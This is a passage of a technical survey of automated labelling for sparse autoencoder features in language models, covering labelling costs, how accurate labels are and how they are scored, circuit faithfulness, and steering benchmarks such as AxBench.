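Nobody has labelled 1.5 million features by hand, so any estimate of the cost of human labelling rests on assumptions. At two minutes per feature, the work would take 50,000 hours, or 25 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. At $20 an hour, it would cost $1 million. Two minutes is probably too little for someone who reads dozens of texts and then tests the label.

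| Method | 1.5 million features | One feature |
|---|---|---|
| A person, two minutes each at $20 an hour | $1,000,000 | 67 cents |
| Earlier automated methods | about $200,000 | 13 cents |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | 0.57 cents |
| Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | 0.09 cents |

In 2025 Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing a million labels with their Llama setup at $200. EleutherAI's figures from the year before, also for writing alone, were $160 with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lowest price had therefore hardly changed, but people had become willing to label more features. Paulo and colleagues released labels for dictionaries of 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B and 262,000 on Llama 3.1 8B. At their rate, writing labels for one 262,000-feature dictionary costs about $52. If each of Llama's 32 layers had a dictionary of that size, writing all the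 labels would cost about $1,700.

Prices per token change quickly, so the token counts are more useful than the dollar figures. EleutherAI's explainer model used about 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens per feature. At $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, labelling a million features would cost $963 + $150, or about $1,100.

Paying for a better explainer may not improve the labels much. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude's labels scored little higher than Llama's, and that both scored similarly to a person's. They had not tuned their prompts for Claude, which might have done better if they had.

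### What it costs to check one

The advertised prices include very little testing. EleutherAI's table lists $3,400 for writing a million labels with Claude and $2,540 for testing them, but the testing covers only five texts per feature. For 1.5 million features, the total is about $8,900, close to the advertised $8,500. A detection test with all 70 texts needs 14 batches of five, so writing the 1.5 million GPT-2 labels with Claude and testing them on every text would cost about $58,000.

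Paulo and colleagues' figures, which assume 100 texts per label, show the same imbalance. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer, testing 100,000 features would cost about $5,500 by detection and $6,200 by fuzzing. Simulation would cost $31,500 if the scorer could predict all the activations in one pass, but that requires probabilities that the companies behind the leading closed models don't provide. Predicting the activations token by token would cost $219,100. The embedding method would cost only $50, so it is useful for a rough first sorting even though its scores agree only weakly with people's.

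With Llama as the scorer, detection costs $588 per 100,000 features, or $5,880 per million. That is 29 times the $200 it costs to write a million labels. The two figures seem to assume different token prices, so the real ratio is smaller. But detection uses 17,000 tokens per feature, while the explainer's input is 1,280 tokens of examples plus instructions, so at any given token price, checking a label this thoroughly costs several times as much as writing it.

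For a researcher with her own hardware, the main constraint is time. On a single graphics card, EleutherAI measured about 3 seconds to write a label, 4 seconds to test it on five texts by detection or fuzzing, and 74 seconds to test it on five texts by simulation. At those speeds, writing labels for 1.5 million features and testing them by detection or fuzzing would take about four months, while simulation alone would take three and a half years.

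### What a complete dictionary would cost

These labelling costs are for dictionaries that have already been trained, and those dictionaries leave out some concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, first published by Anthropic in 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2026) examined which concepts had their own feature in dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries, and concluded that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion active features.

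A simple model shows where such a number could come from. A feature lowers the training loss only when its concept is present, so a dictionary with room for N features will tend to learn the N most frequent concepts. Suppose a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, and the most common concept is present on every token. The second is then present on every second token, and the thousandth on one token in a thousand. A concept found once in a billion tokens has rank one billion.

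The estimate of a billion features is rough because it depends heavily on how fast frequency falls with rank. If frequency falls with rank to the power of 1.5, the same concept is number one million, since 1,000,000 to the power of 1.5 is a billion. The estimate could therefore be wrong by a large factor.

In a sparse autoencoder for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, each feature has an encoder row and a decoder direction, both 4,096 numbers long. A billion features would need about 8 trillion numbers, roughly a thousand times as many as the model itself contains. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all of a model's features would take much more computing power than training the model. The $200,000 cost of writing a billion labels seems small by comparison, and even the $5.9 million cost of checking them by detection might not be the main obstacle. Writing the labels by hand, at two minutes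 each, would take 33 million hours.

Examples of rare features are also harder to collect. If a concept appears once in a billion tokens, a researcher should expect to run the model on 40 billion tokens to find 40 examples. Even in the 131,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that about 15% of the features in each layer were never active in their 10-million-token sample, and that 30% were active no more than 200 times. Longer passages and text closer to the dictionary's training data lowered both percentages. In a 16,000-feature dictionary for the same model, only about 10% were active fewer than 200 times.

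*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes rough estimates of how many concepts Claude 3 Sonnet contains. They all assume that Sonnet is about as big as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which is itself a guess. The estimate is about 67 million if the number of concepts grows with the square of the activation's length, and perhaps 500 million if it depends on how much information the model could have memorised. These figures suggest that a billion concepts may be too many for a model of that size, though both are far larger than the dictionaries that EleutherAI labelled.

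Making a dictionary larger doesn't guarantee that the extra features get used. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that only 12 million of the 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were alive. Dead features don't need labels, so at $200 per million features, skipping them cuts the cost of writing labels from $6,800 to $2,400, but it doesn't reduce the cost of training.

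### Labelling only the features that matter

A researcher with a specific question may need to label only part of the dictionary. Suppose she wants to know why a model gave a certain answer to a ten-token prompt. In the dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues used, fewer than 60 features are active on any one token, so fewer than 600 are involved at a given layer. Labelling them by hand at two minutes each would take up to 20 hours. If she first ablates each feature and keeps only the 30 whose removal changes the answer most, the labelling takes one hour.

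EleutherAI did something similar for a circuit, a set of connected features that together carry out a task. The task was to predict people's professions from a dataset of short biographies. EleutherAI used Llama to label every feature in that circuit and no others in the dictionary. One can also make the dictionary smaller by training it only on text from the relevant field, such as biology textbooks.

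This answers the billion-feature argument well as long as the researcher knows in advance what she is looking for and can produce texts that contain it. It doesn't help someone who needs a complete inventory, because she can't choose prompts for a dangerous concept that nobody has thought of.

For dictionaries of ordinary size, labelling only some of the features saves little money. If labels for a 262,000-feature dictionary cost $52, writing them all is cheaper than paying a researcher for a morning to decide which ones to skip. She can then search the complete set by keyword, as a rough index. It makes more sense to be selective about which labels to check carefully, because checking is the expensive part. EleutherAI similarly recommends using cheap methods to map the features and slower, more detailed ones for those that turn out to be relevant.

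A keyword search finds a feature only if its label mentions the search term. In Chanin and colleagues' example of absorption, a search for "starts with S" would find feature 6510 but probably miss feature 1085, whose label would just be "short". None of the prices per million labels includes the ablation tests needed to catch such a case.

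## How accurate the labels are

A high score shows that a label predicts where a feature is active in the test texts. The score's usefulness depends on which texts the researcher chose.

Take the label "the word 'stop' after 'don't'", which fitted all the strongest examples of a feature that is also active after "won't". Suppose a researcher tests it on 1,000 texts. The counts are invented:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
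|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 40 | 2 |
| Label doesn't fit | 60 | 898 |

The label fits 42 texts and the feature is active on 40 of them, so the label's precision is 95%. But the feature is active on 100 texts in total, so the label's recall is only 40%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.56. If the researcher had taken her active texts only from the strongest examples, recall would have been 100% and she would not have noticed the problem.

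Paulo and colleagues varied the examples they showed to the explainer. When they used only the examples that activated a feature most strongly, the labels were concise and described those examples well, but missed much of the feature's other activity. A wider sample produced labels that covered more of this activity, though some were too broad to be informative.

The choice of test texts also affects the score. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported significantly lower scores on random texts alone than on a mixture of top and random texts, although the sparse autoencoder features still scored higher than the alternatives.

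### High scores, wrong labels

An early audit showed how far a good score can be from an accurate label. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined the labels that GPT-4 had written for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8. (OpenAI's summary gave a lower count.)

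Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and write a sentence around each one. If the label was right, the neuron would be active on all of these sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fitted the label.

The labels had an average precision of 0.64, an average recall of 0.50 and a mean F1 score of 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had a mean F1 score of zero. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday and in one about Philadelphia, but not in one about Thursday. Another neuron, whose label included the word "most", was active on "most people" but not on "the most talented artist".

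Within this group, the original scores did not predict which labels were accurate, and their correlation with F1 was −0.1. All 300 labels had scored at least 0.8, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation. But a researcher who picked labels from the top of OpenAI's list would have been choosing from this same group.

Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of texts used for each score, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the score reflects this only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance of this is about 0.5%.

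They also tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model uses. In one task, GPT-2 XL completes sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". If a set of neurons carries the location, replacing their activations with those from a sentence about another country should change the answer to that country's capital. Except for labels about numbers, neurons chosen using GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because they were active on the relevant words had far more effect, so the model did use neurons in these layers for the tasks, but the labels were a poor guide to which ones.

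These results are about neurons, and researchers have since moved largely to sparse autoencoder features, which are easier to label. Paulo and colleagues cite the audit as a reason for adding their intervention score. The audit also found that more than 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the vague phrase "related to". It is hard to tell, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta. Huang and colleagues suggested writing labels in a formal language instead of English, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) has since tried a structured language.

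### When the texts change

A label can also be accurate on one collection of texts and wrong on another. Šekrst and Geld point out that a predictive test can't distinguish what a direction responds to from something that occurs alongside it. If every French text in a sample is a recipe, the label "recipes" could predict the activity of a feature that responds to French about as well as the label "French" does, but it would fail on a French newspaper.

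Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much label scores depend on such choices. They used about 250 features in each experiment, from Pythia-160M and a larger open model, Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. Their measure of reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that each feature keeps its score whatever the researcher changes. They count anything below 0.5 as poor and anything from 0.75 as good. Each cell gives Pythia first and Apertus second:

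| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Some of the sensitivity to the corpus may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. This doesn't explain the sensitivity to the random draw, where the corpus stays the same. For simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Low agreement could also mean that the features differ little in how well they can be labelled, but that would be just as bad for someone trying to choose the best ones.

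Averages hide the variation in individual features' scores. The mean detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, so an average over many features is much safer to quote than the score of any one feature. Comparing averages from different papers still requires care, because the procedure accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the sparse autoencoder did.

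Agreement between labellers doesn't show that a label is accurate. EleutherAI reports that language models and people write similar labels, but a person and a model given the same unrepresentative examples can make the same mistake. Van der Ben and colleagues found that a feature's labels stayed similar in meaning across their experiments even when the scores varied substantially.

### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

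One way to check what a score measures is to apply it where there should be nothing to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. They randomised all the weights in one version, randomised all but the trained token embeddings in another, and used Pythia's weights from before training in a third.

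They also needed a case where labelling should fail, so they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with new random noise every time the token occurred. The token "cat", for example, never had the same embedding twice.

Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each sparse autoencoder and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, scores for the random models overlapped with those for the trained model, while the noise version scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low, but the gap between random and trained versions was narrower in larger models.

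This can happen because a random network still treats the same word in much the same way each time. Suppose an activation is 2a + b, where a and b are the directions of two concepts. If the network multiplies it by a random matrix W, the result is 2Wa + Wb. The directions are now Wa and Wb, but their strengths are still 2 and 1, and a sparse autoencoder can find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks may make their inputs sparser. They did not determine how much each effect contributes.

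The features are mostly simple. In a Pythia-6.9B with random weights, one was active on the word "small" and another on "tasks". A third was active on "Stark", in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but Llama labelled it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A reader who saw only that label might think the network had a concept of authority.

Heap and colleagues measured how simple a feature is by its entropy, which is low when the feature's activation is concentrated on a few tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It tended to be lower in the random models, whose features didn't become more complex in later layers. In the random Pythia-6.9B models, features active on more kinds of token generally had worse labels.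 The trained model also had features active on many different tokens that still fitted their labels well.

Most commenters in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* thought the score was at fault. One noted that Anthropic had already tested a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. Anthropic found many features for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", and couldn't make much sense of the rest. The commenter argued that single-token features raise the scores because they are the easiest to label. Another commenter would bet strongly that features from random networks are much worse than features from real language models.

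The problem remained when *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, repeated the comparison with detection instead of fuzzing. The trained model scored only slightly higher. Gerasimov and colleagues also got high detection scores from a random GPT-2, but the random model's features did not reappear when they retrained the sparse autoencoder from another seed. Stability across seeds could therefore distinguish the trained model from the random one even though the label score couldn't.

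These replies are compatible with what Heap and colleagues claim, since they don't deny that sparse autoencoders find more in a trained model than in a random one. Their experiment shows that a high average score is not evidence that the labelled features reflect anything the model learned. A researcher who wants to claim that the features do reflect learning should test a random model too. The labels themselves can still be accurate, as "the word 'small'" is for a feature that is active on "small".

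### What activates a feature and what it promotes

The labels in these tests describe the texts on which a feature is active, so they can miss how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and that makes words about war more likely. Although either fact alone is misleading, together they suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

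They compared the usual method, which writes a label from the texts that activate a feature most, with two methods that look at the output. The first, VocabProj, applies the logit lens to the feature's decoder direction, d:

w = W_U LayerNorm(d)

where LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step and w has one score per token. GPT-4o mini writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. This takes a single matrix multiplication, but it ignores whatever the later layers would do to the direction.

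The second method, TokenChange, takes those layers into account by running the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, first normally and then with the feature held at a high value. It averages the change in each token's score over all positions and prompts. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the 20 tokens whose scores rose most and the 20 whose scores fell most.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested every label in two ways:

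- **Input:** Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the feature is more active, on average, on the first five.
- **Output:** The model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", while the researchers amplify the feature at four different strengths. They do the same with two random features. GPT-4o mini reads the label and the three sets of texts, and the label passes if it picks the right set. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

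The input test is fairly easy to pass. The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad but would probably pass, because at least one of the five sentences would likely contain "don't stop" and the other five wouldn't contain "stop" at all. The researchers acknowledge that the output test is noisy, so they ran both tests on more than 12,000 features and neurons from Gemma-2 2B, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

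Labels based on activating texts did better on the input test, and labels based on the output did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15–30%. Combining the methods usually gave the best results on both tests. For Gemma-2, combining them beat the best single method by 6–10%. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where a set of neuron labels from the research lab Transluce did best on the input test. Transluce had written several labels per neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score, which is close to what the input test measures.

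The low-compute methods also did reasonably well on the input side. For features in Gemma-2's residual stream, labels that combined VocabProj and TokenChange scored only 3.5 points lower than labels based on activating texts. VocabProj worked worse in early layers, where the direction still has many layers to pass through. Both methods depend on the vocabulary, so they work less well for features that are hard to put into words, such as one that tracks a token's position in the text.

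The researchers compared the input and output labels by hand for 100 Gemma-2 features whose labels had passed both tests. In 41 cases the two labels were similar. In 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, such as war and business. In another 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in the remaining 13 the two had no clear relation. So even when both labels pass, a researcher who reads only one will often get an incomplete description of the feature.

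Output labels can also reveal features that ordinary labelling skips. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma-2 features that the public label database Neuronpedia listed as dead, and wrote prompts from their output labels and tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream and 9.1% of those from the MLP blocks. Many activated on only the marker that begins a text and one well-chosen token. Some "dead" features are therefore ones that the sample of texts never activated, so leaving them unlabelled saves money but risks missing something real.

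### Better tests and labelling agents

Newer evaluations are meant to identify what is wrong with a bad label as well as how bad it is. *FADE* (2025) gives each label four scores. Clarity measures whether texts written to match the label activate the feature. Responsiveness measures whether natural texts activate the feature more strongly the better they match the label. Purity measures whether the feature activates strongly only on the labelled concept. Faithfulness measures whether the concept appears in the model's output when researchers change the feature's strength.

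The pattern of scores can help show whether the problem is in the feature or its label. One feature in *FADE* responded strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowered its clarity and purity. The problem was in the feature, and the label could hardly have been improved. Another feature had too broad a label, which lowered its responsiveness and purity.

A feature can also stay inactive on text that fits its label. For example, the feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because another feature has absorbed that word, yet the miss counts against the label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) separates poor labels from unreliable features by measuring, without first writing a label, how reliably a feature activates on the texts it should respond to. If the feature misses many of them, a better label won't help.

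Training a model specifically to write labels can also improve them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) does this, using the feature's activations to guide which labels the model learns to prefer. Its labels scored 68 on the input measure, compared with 49 for Neuronpedia's, and 76 compared with 69 on the output measure. The advantage on the output measure is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 12.7 points.

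The labelling agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) keeps hypotheses about what activates a feature, what the feature does to the output, and what function connects the two. It tests these by editing texts to see when the feature becomes active and by intervening on the feature, then revises whichever hypothesis fits the results badly. It stores successful revisions as skills to reuse on other features.

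By default, the agent uses a text that activates the feature and intervenes at the token where the feature is most active. This is closer to the conditions in which the feature normally activates than amplifying it after "I think". A feature that promotes "war" in business news might do something different, or nothing useful, in a sentence about the weather. But each new experiment requires running the model again, so these labels take more compute than labels an explainer writes in a single pass.

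## Whether sparse autoencoder features are the units the model computes with

Even accurately labelled features may not be the units the model computes with, because a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, not to find the units that later layers use. Researchers test this by measuring how well the model performs when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and how the output changes when they change individual features.

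### What the reconstruction leaves out

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation as the sum of two parts:

x = x̂ + ε

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and ε is the error, the part the features don't capture. In their SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small open model, the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

The usual measure of reconstruction quality is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average activation.

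A reconstruction can score well on this measure and still lose information that the model uses. With k = 1, the two-feature dictionary from the earlier example reconstructed the activation (2, 1) as (1.2, 1.6), so the error is (0.8, −0.6). The squared length of the error is 1 and that of the activation is 5, so the reconstruction scores 80%. Suppose a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with (0.8, −0.6). The result is 1 for the original activation but 0.96 − 0.96 = 0 for the reconstruction.

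Researchers therefore also substitute the reconstruction for the activation and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Suppose the model normally gives the correct token a probability of 50% (a loss of 0.69), but gives it 40% after the substitution (a loss of 0.92). The loss has risen by about 0.22. To judge whether that is a lot, researchers can compare it with the rise when they replace the activation with its average. If that lowers the probability to 5% (a loss of 3.00), the SAE has recovered 90% of the difference, which sounds impressive partly because the average is such a poor substitute for the activation.

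An SAE can also get a good reconstruction from the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were far more common than others, as concepts are in real text. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but the top-k SAE recovered only 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. When every direction was equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

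The error ε matters most to someone who wants to explain how the model reached an answer. No features represent the error, so it has no labels, but later layers still take it as input. If an answer depends partly on ε, an explanation in terms of features is incomplete even if the labels are accurate.

### A circuit made of features

Marks and colleagues looked for the features that Pythia-70M uses to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. They paired each sentence with one whose subject has the other number, such as "The athletes that the managers like", and proceeded as follows:

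1. Run the model on both sentences and record the strength of every feature and the value of every error term.
2. Measure the model's preference between the two verb forms as a difference in log probability, m.
3. Estimate how much m would change if a feature took its strength from the other sentence.
4. Keep the features and error terms with the largest effects, and estimate the connections between them in a similar way.

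Running the model separately for every feature would make step 3 far too slow, so they treat m as a straight-line function of each feature's strength and estimate the effect by multiplying the slope by the change in strength. If the slope is 0.3 and the strength falls from 2 to 0, the estimated change in m is −0.6. The simplest version gets every estimate from two runs of the model and one backward pass, which calculates the slopes. It underestimated some effects in early layers, so they used a slower version that combines the slopes at several points between the two strengths.

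They then tested each circuit with an actual intervention, setting everything outside it to its average value and measuring m again. A circuit's faithfulness is

(m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m for the full model − m with everything ablated)

If these three values of m are 3, 0 and 4, the faithfulness is 0.75. Across four kinds of sentence, circuits of fewer than 100 nodes (features and error terms) explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Ablating a few nodes from the circuit also eliminated the model's ability to do the task, even when the researchers left all the error terms in place. This is good evidence that the model uses those features for agreement.

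For the athlete sentence and others like it, Marks and colleagues examined a circuit of 86 nodes. Some features in the embeddings and MLPs detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundaries of the clause between the subject and the verb. The model uses these to carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where a last group of features promotes singular or plural verb forms. The model handles a phrase such as "near the cars" in much the same way.

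This explanation is satisfying, but the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21. The researchers had set a high threshold in step 4 to leave few enough nodes to label by hand. The readable account therefore covers about a fifth of the behaviour, and some of its nodes are error terms. When the researchers removed the residual stream's error terms from their circuits, the model performed much worse.

They also used labels to repair a classifier. It was supposed to distinguish professors from nurses, but in its training data gender predicted profession perfectly. On balanced data, it got the profession right 62% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time. Someone then read the features in the classifier's circuit and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54%, close to chance. Some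 retraining then raised accuracy to 93%. The labels were accurate enough to guide the intended repair without any data in which gender failed to predict profession.

### Do circuits need a dictionary?

Anthropic's circuit-tracing work of 2025 replaced SAEs with cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder also has a sparse dictionary, but it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single activation. The resulting attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which features contributed to which later features and to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied one task in which the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It can do this through a hidden step, first getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

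Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated this case study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without any dictionary. They found small sets of neurons that handled single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering them. This supports the idea that models do take the hidden step, and it means that a researcher can find the step without learning new features.

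Arora and colleagues also returned to the subject-verb task with the larger Llama 3.1 8B. Marks and colleagues had used the word "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation, including the coordinates of an MLP's output. A matrix has already mixed the MLP's neurons together in that output, so there is little reason for one coordinate to mean anything. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before the mixing, and this alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAE features. About 200 neurons then reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

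A circuit of neurons can be as small and faithful as a circuit of SAE features, so a small, faithful circuit of features doesn't show that those features are the model's units. Neurons also have no reconstruction error. Features keep the advantage of being easier to read, as Anthropic's hand ratings showed. The crowdworkers hired by Marks and colleagues also found features more interpretable, though their comparison used the looser definition of a neuron.

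### AxBench: steering with a labelled feature

If the model computes with a feature labelled "the Golden Gate Bridge", amplifying it should make the model write about the bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts per layer from existing labels for public SAE features. Each method had to make the model follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its response.

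Another language model gave each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives two examples of this scoring. With an "alcohol" feature amplified, Gemma gave the correct French for "good evening" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The response got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. With a "China" feature amplified, a request for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, produced a guide to Beijing. That response got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

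Wu and colleagues report these average scores:

| Method | How it brings in the concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a request written by another language model | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of extra weights on examples | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction from examples | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.239 |
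| SAE feature | Adds the decoder direction of the labelled feature | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Adds the direction that a classifier uses to detect the concept | 0.098 |

Losing to prompting is a problem for anyone who wants to use SAEs to control a model, but it is weak evidence about how the model computes, since Gemma's developers trained it to follow prompts. The loss to difference in means is more informative because that method also adds a single direction at the same layer. Its direction takes almost no work to find, but it does require labelled examples. Wu and colleagues supplied 144 per concept, half of them containing the concept, while the SAE had learned its features without any.

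They suspected that poor labels were part of the problem, because automated labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. To partly correct for this, they used the labelled examples to pick the feature that detected the concept best. This made the SAE a far better detector, but its steering score fell slightly, to 0.157, so a feature that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily make the model write about it.

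### Choosing features by their effect

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed the explanation that some features mainly track what is in the text ("input features") and others mainly influence what the model writes next ("output features").

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat the word "school", as though continuing from "primary", rather than write about primary things. Another feature, in layer 22, promoted "hair" and its variants, although it was active on different tokens. Amplifying it moderately made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at a high strength the model just repeated "hair".

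Arad and colleagues find output features with a cheap test. They list the 20 tokens that a feature most promotes according to the logit lens, amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and see which of the 20 now ranks highest. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, the feature's output score is essentially

(1 − r/V) × p

A feature that gives one of its own tokens a high probability gets an output score close to that probability. The "hair" feature scored 0.81, while the "primary" feature scored 0.000005. Features with high output scores were mostly in later layers, and few features had both high input and high output scores.

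On AxBench's tasks for the larger Gemma model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (an 86% increase) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). In the original benchmark, LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580 at those layers, and prompting scored about 1.07. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report is relative to AxBench's sparse autoencoder scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Their own unfiltered features already beat those scores, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the judge was inconsistent.

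The filter also makes the task easier because it drops every concept whose feature fails the test, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find that its feature was dropped.

More recent work suggests that features for steering could be chosen better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. Other features that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour can steer it about as well, and some may be fragments of a feature that has split. How hard a feature is to steer also depends on the layer. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of the features tested in layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model needed more than the strongest push available, compared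 with 46% in layer 36.

### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

If a good label showed that the model uses a feature, SAEs with better labels should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six sparsity levels. They scored each SAE on interpretability, based on how well labels predicted its features' activity, and on steering, using AxBench.

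They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of SAEs, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54, and disappeared among the densest.

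Wang and colleagues also proposed choosing the features that, when amplified, most change the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, whether up or down. This raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 9B from 0.142 to 0.289, compared with 0.255 when features were chosen by output score. Their averages over all three models imply an advantage of about 30% over the output score. Their headline figure is 52.5%, which may come from averaging the improvement over individual SAEs.

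They conclude that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes once one has selected good features. Their evidence is a tau of −0.069 between an SAE's interpretability and how much it gains from the selection. This supports only the weaker claim that more interpretable SAEs don't gain more than others. If every SAE gained the same percentage, their ranking by steering performance would not change, and the link would remain. The study also compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether the best-labelled feature within one dictionary is a good choice for steering.

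### The rebuttal of 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen addressed that last question by changing how features get their labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where people attach tags such as "baseball" to their questions. For each feature and tag, they checked how well the feature's activity in a post predicted whether the post had the tag. They then discarded features with very low output scores, along with tags that had too few posts, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

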